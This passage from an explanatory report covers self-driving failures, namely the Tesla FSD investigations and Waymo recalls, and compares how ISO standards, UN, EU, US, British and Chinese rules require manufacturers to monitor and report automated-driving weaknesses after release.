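Failures of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) are harder to interpret because a driver is supposed to catch them. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) lists 58 initial reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a car entered an intersection at a red light and hit another vehicle. By December, NHTSA was examining 62 complaints, as Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*.

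The investigation grew out of complaints and crash reports. Neither account mentions Tesla's own monitoring finding anything. Some owners complained that the system had failed to recognise traffic signals correctly, which would be a perception error. But a car can also recognise a red light and enter the intersection because of a planning error. Investigators would need the car's internal data to distinguish the two errors, and even that might not be enough with an end-to-end network.

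Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. According to Ott, regulators say many drivers involved in accidents received no warning before the car behaved erratically. Both can be true, because a driver can be legally responsible and still have too little time to react. Tesla updated the software in the week the investigation began, but Xinhua does not report whether the update addressed red lights, so it is impossible to judge whether any fix worked.

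NHTSA opened its separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility in October 2024, after four crashes. In March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026) reports that the agency had by then linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and was examining six more. FSD relies on cameras, and NHTSA is examining whether the system detects when glare or dust degrades their view and warns the driver in time. In several of the crashes, the car lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

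In these crashes, both the perception system and the runtime monitor meant to detect a degraded view appear to have failed. They are the clearest sign of silent failures in the public record, because a car that doesn't detect its degraded view may not save a recording either. According to Tesla's own analysis, its update to the monitor might have helped in only a minority of the incidents.

Driver supervision can also fail. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy added warnings and checks. After further crashes in cars that had received it, NHTSA began to examine in April 2024 whether the remedy worked.

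### Which part failed?

Waymo does not mention a neural network in its filings on school buses, freeway construction zones and floods. In all three, the field for a description of the cause is empty, and what the company reveals about causes appears under other headings. The public record therefore supports only a rough classification:

| Failure | What the record points to | What it leaves open |
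|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction combined with a priority rule | Whether a DNN made the prediction; the cause of later incidents |
| Construction zones, April and May 2026 | Perception, planning or both | Which failed in each event |
| Flooded road | Planning | Whether people wrote the rule or a network learned it |
| Hidden police officer | Memory of an earlier signal | Which component should have stored it |
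| FSD at red lights | Not established | Perception, planning and the driver's part |
| FSD in poor visibility | Perception and the check on camera quality | How much time the driver had to react |

The evidence points mainly to a perception failure only in the last case. In the others, the car often had at least some of the information it needed. It detected the flood, and it had already obeyed the officer's signal. Better object detection alone would not have corrected these failures. But the selection is biased towards behaviour visible from outside the car, so it misses most silent failures.

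Earlier Waymo recalls were similarly varied. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions one over how the vehicles predicted a towed vehicle's movement and another over how they responded to poles and similar fixed objects.

### Who found the failures?

The public record explicitly credits the company's own monitoring with the first discovery of only one of the six failures, the one involving school buses. A television station and two school districts also found incidents in that case. In three more, Waymo acted soon after the events or after a crash, but the record does not show who reported them. Both Tesla investigations relied on complaints or crash reports. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on another outside complaint, a petition claiming that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed speed limits in school zones. According to the agency's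 *ODI Resume* (2026), the petitioner supplied three links to video footage. NHTSA has yet to decide whether the claims merit an investigation.

This count probably underestimates how many faults internal monitoring finds. A company that finds a fault early and removes it in a routine update may never need to file a recall, so the count would miss that fault. Waymo itself identified the cause of the school-bus failure, which no outside observer could have done from video. Outsiders can report only what they happen to see. Austin's buses had cameras that recorded passing cars, but most places where a driving system can fail have nothing comparable.

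Outside observers were especially useful after a correction. Waymo stated that its November 2025 update had improved performance around school buses, and the school district's bus cameras then recorded further violations. Bus cameras can catch violations that a manufacturer misses, because they record any car that passes, whatever the cause, whereas a manufacturer tends to check whether the fault it diagnosed is gone.

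Like roadside cameras, the Austin recordings could also show how much a company's monitoring misses. Waymo could check its own logs to see how many of the district's 22 cases it had already flagged, but its recall filing lists only the first event it found and the 12 citations it linked to the defect.

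## What must manufacturers monitor and report after release?

A manufacturer that discovers a weakness in its network does not always have to report it. International standards describe how manufacturers should monitor their vehicles, and laws determine what they must report and to whom. Most reporting duties begin with a crash or another visible event, but a network can fail to detect a pedestrian without causing one.

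### Monitoring under the ISO standards

Clause 13 of ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers the operation phase. The manufacturer has to define a field monitoring process before release and run it afterwards. Engineers look for previously unidentified hazards, functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and for changes in the surroundings, such as new traffic rules or new kinds of vehicle. When they find one, they reassess the residual risk and decide whether to change the function. Manufacturers therefore have to look for cases like the pedestrians in carnival costumes, but the clause does not specify which clips the cars should save or how many such encounters may go unrecorded.

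Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers measures for the AI system itself during operation. Developers plan how they will collect field data, check whether the assumptions in their assurance argument still hold, and decide when to retrain. They must validate and approve a retrained network again before installing it in cars. These measures address distribution shift and regressions more directly than ISO 21448 does.

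ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of a complete ADS, as well as safety work after release. It replaced a 2020 ISO report that developed from the carmakers' white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving*.

A manufacturer has to follow these documents only if a law or contract requires it to, for example a contract between a carmaker and its supplier. Even then, the findings stay inside the company unless another rule requires the company to report them.

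### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely related texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an index of vehicle regulations.

Both texts leave much of the judgement to the manufacturer. In March 2026, Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reports than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) records. The rules therefore set no maximum miss rate for pedestrians. The manufacturer proposes its own limits, and an authority or auditor judges whether its argument for them is convincing.

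The first duty is to operate a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and handling risks over the whole life of the ADS. Auditors examine these procedures and can establish that a company reviews clips from its fleet, but not whether the review would find a pedestrian in a costume.

The manufacturer must also present a safety case. It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to the summary of the global text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The test environments, including the virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). For a camera network, the evidence of credibility should include showing that the network responds to simulated images as it does to real ones.

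After release, the manufacturer must monitor the system continuously and report on it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes duties to report critical and significant occurrences. An annex lists the reportable occurrences by type of report, which besides crashes include failures to meet the rules' requirements and issues that pose an unreasonable risk to safety.

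### Which crashes count as critical?

One criterion for a critical occurrence is delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. The UN rule on crash recorders for larger buses and trucks contains no representative delta-V threshold. A European Commission proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would let makers of these vehicles choose their own.

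Delta-V is a good measure of how violent a crash is for the people in the car, but a poor one for pedestrians. If a car of mass M strikes a pedestrian of mass m at speed v and they briefly move together, the car's speed changes by

Δv = v · m/(M + m)

When an 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg person at 40 km/h, the impact changes the car's speed (Δv) by 1.6 km/h. Hard braking at the same moment slows the car by about another 4 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Crash recorders commonly use a threshold of 8 km/h within that time, so this collision would not reach it. Hitting a parked car of equal mass would, because the speed would change by 20 km/h. A rule meant to catch collisions with undetected pedestrians therefore needs other triggers as well, such as an injury or any contact with a person.

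In October 2026, Britain submitted a list of problems in the new rules and asked for clearer definitions, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It called the definition of "critical occurrence" logically inconsistent and said it was unclear how the thresholds for single events interact with the categories for systemic problems. It also noted that the rules do not require a record when remote staff switch the system off. Because of such gaps, a manufacturer and an authority could disagree about whether an event needs a report.

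### What the data recorder keeps

Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data from the ADS. A May 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In the Tempe crash, such a recording would have covered all 5.6 seconds between the first detection of Elaine Herzberg and the impact.

Images let investigators check whether a pedestrian was visible. To find out whether the network detected the person, they also need the network's output at the time, but an end-to-end network may not provide it. In October 2026, Japan named limited insight into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficult accident investigations as concerns about end-to-end systems, and proposed considering specific requirements for such systems. A recorder is also of little use against silent failures, because they produce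 no event for it to record.

### When the rules take effect

S&P Global expected the rules to come into force within a month of adoption, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that the secretary of the responsible UN working party told the news agency AFP he expected January 2027.

The second date is right for the UN Regulation, which falls under a 1958 agreement. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's parties of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one fifth of them object within six months, the Regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. It will not bind parties that objected, and a party that accepts the text can still announce that it will not apply the Regulation from that date.

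The global text falls under a 1998 agreement. After a vote establishes it, each party starts its own process to turn all or part of it into national law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. A party that decides it cannot do so only has to explain why in writing. The United States and China belong to the 1998 agreement but not the 1958 one, so reporting duties in both countries depend on national rules.

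### The European Union and driver assistance

Since 2022, the EU has had a regulation for driverless vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a set area or along a set route, and for automated parking. In it, the European Commission distinguishes between monitoring and reporting. Monitoring includes data from other sources as well as the manufacturer's own. Reporting covers only what the manufacturer passes on as evidence of how safe the system is in service. Under these definitions, recordings from a school bus camera would count as monitoring data, but an authority that relied on reporting would see them only if the manufacturer included them.

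The regulation also provides for a software identification number, which helps an authority distinguish reports about different software versions. An amendment that entered into force on 24 March 2026 removed the limit on the number of vehicles with automated parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). More of these vehicles will produce more evidence, but mostly about driving at low speeds and in car parks.

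UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that a driver must supervise, which fall outside both the UN rules of June 2026 and this EU regulation. It includes a section on monitoring these systems in operation. In the EU, the technical requirements of Regulation No. 171 apply only to cars with such a system, according to the European Union.

Another UN regulation, No. 157, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on suitable roads. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal to make manufacturers report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car. That authority would then have 14 days to upload information about the remedy to a database it shares with other authorities. Authorities in other countries could then learn of the weakness, but the public might not.

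### Crash reports in the United States

Manufacturers in the United States do not need government approval before they sell a vehicle, so reports from vehicles in service matter more there. Under a standing order from 2021, NHTSA collects crash reports from makers of ADS and driver assistance systems, their equipment suppliers and the operators of automated vehicles. The order also covers prototypes on public roads. It applies to a crash if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a last-moment handover of control does not exempt a company from reporting.

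NHTSA amended the order for the third time in June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash, such as one in which somebody dies or needs hospital treatment. Companies must report less serious ADS crashes monthly, but don't have to file monthly reports on driver assistance. NHTSA publishes the data, but companies can ask it to keep some information confidential, including the description of what happened, as Tesla has done.

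A company has to report a crash only once it learns of it. Waymo can hardly miss a crash involving one of its own taxis, but Tesla does not learn of many minor crashes involving its cars. The published counts therefore partly reflect how well each company monitors its cars. The order also does not require companies to report mileage, which researchers would need to calculate a crash rate.

The order does not cover events without a crash, so Waymo did not have to report under it that its cars had passed school buses or driven into closed freeway lanes. However, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect, and NHTSA publishes the notice. This duty can cover a weakness that has not hurt anyone, but only if the company decides that the weakness is a safety defect.

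NHTSA has not yet turned the global text into binding rules. Instead, in July 2026 it began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance. The planned chapters include data reporting and monitoring after release. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes a company responsible for each authorised system, which must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety-relevant information or gives false information, and the penalty is higher if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This is a stronger incentive to be open than a duty to fill in a form, because it also covers what the company knows from near misses and its own analyses.

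The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to publish a report every year. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame. More detailed reporting duties depend on further regulations. As of 2025, the government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

China's national standard GB 44497-2024 requires data recorders for automated driving. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's corresponding regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that sells the same car in Europe, America and China will therefore have to prepare different reports about the same network.

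### Would the reports reveal a network's weakness?

Suppose a fleet of a million cars meets 1,000 costumed pedestrians each year, and ten of them step in front of a car and are injured. If the system causes only a fifth as many injuries as human drivers do, the fleet still causes about 1,500 a year. The authority can connect the ten relevant reports among those 1,500 only if somebody has described the clothing.

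| Duty | What starts it | What the authority learns about undetected pedestrians at the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| American crash reports | A crash | Nothing |
| American recall notice | The manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists | The weakness, but only after that decision |
| UN reports | A critical occurrence or an unreasonable risk | Depends on how the manufacturer rates the risk |
| UN data recorder | A recorded event | Nothing |
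| Britain's ban on withholding information | The company has information relevant to safety | Whatever the company has noticed and must disclose |

The unreasonable-risk category is the most promising part of the UN rules because it does not require a crash. Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would apply it to performance limitations that affect driving within the ODD and either arise from events that pose an unreasonable risk or exceed the expected variation. A detector's failure to detect most people in costumes could qualify. But the manufacturer knows best what variation it expected, and a good average can hide poor detection of one group, such as road workers in the case of SMIRK.

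The same proposal would delete two examples from the guidance: an identified reduction in safety margins and a breach of overall thresholds for exposure to hazards. Both resemble safety performance indicators and could alert an authority before a crash. Without them, manufacturers could more easily treat a trend as normal variation.

Another proposal would change the list of reportable occurrences so that it no longer gives "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, the reason is that an ADS does not cause every collision it is involved in and cannot avoid every one. That is a fair point about blame, but letting the manufacturer sort collisions by fault first could hide weaknesses in the system. For example, a manufacturer might blame a collision on a pedestrian who appeared suddenly, when the pedestrian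 may have been visible for two seconds before the network detected them. Waymo's comparison with human drivers avoids judging fault by including every crash.

The European Commission wants to add indicators that give a warning before anyone is hurt. In October 2026, it presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of human drivers. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. Guessing would give 0.5.

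These indicators are useful for detecting a car that follows too closely, but less useful for detecting perception errors, because an ADS normally calculates both quantities from the objects it has detected. Crashes may also develop differently with a human driver than with a network. An indicator of perception quality would need an independent check, such as a larger network in a data centre that re-examines random clips. The manufacturer could then report an estimated miss rate for each group of road users and the number of clips used to estimate it.

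### Confidentiality and disclosure

Manufacturers have several reasons not to publish such figures. Recordings of rare failures are expensive to collect, and a competitor could use them to improve its own network. Someone could exploit a published weakness, for example by placing an object that makes cars brake. Publishing clips would expose the people in them. Engineers may also write more cautiously if every internal analysis could end up in court, which is why aviation has long had confidential reporting schemes.

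Companies can also object that raw counts penalise careful monitoring. Suppose one company's cars make 100 dangerous errors and its monitoring finds 80, while another company's cars make 200 and its monitoring finds 40. The second company looks twice as safe although its cars make twice as many errors. This is a good argument against publishing counts alone, but a weaker one for publishing nothing, because each company could also publish its mileage and an estimate of the share of errors it finds.

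The first argument for disclosure is that the people at risk cannot judge a safety case they are not allowed to read. Disclosure also lets outsiders check a company's claims, as they can with Waymo's crash comparison. If a company disclosed a newly found weakness, other manufacturers could test their own networks for it before someone is hurt. This would be especially valuable if several companies had trained on similar data.

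Giving different readers different data can reconcile most of these interests. The public needs mileage, events, software versions and the status of each correction, none of which reveals how a network works. Authorities and independent investigators need the recordings and the network's outputs. Only the recordings and outputs raise serious privacy and trade-secret problems, so access to them should be controlled.

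Confidentiality can also keep information from the carmaker. The British government and its approval agency have begun to consider approving an ADS as a separate unit, which a supplier could sell to several carmakers. Authorities would not have to repeat the same assessment for every model, but they list withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. A carmaker that receives only the final list of detected objects cannot analyse why the network missed a person, and a supplier without access to the cars never learns about the missed detection.

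The European Commission's candidate amendments of October 2026 address several of these points. They include measurable criteria for the classes of occurrence, leading indicators, confidentiality rules for shared data, and a process for correcting the problems found and, if necessary, reviewing the approval. They would also require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.
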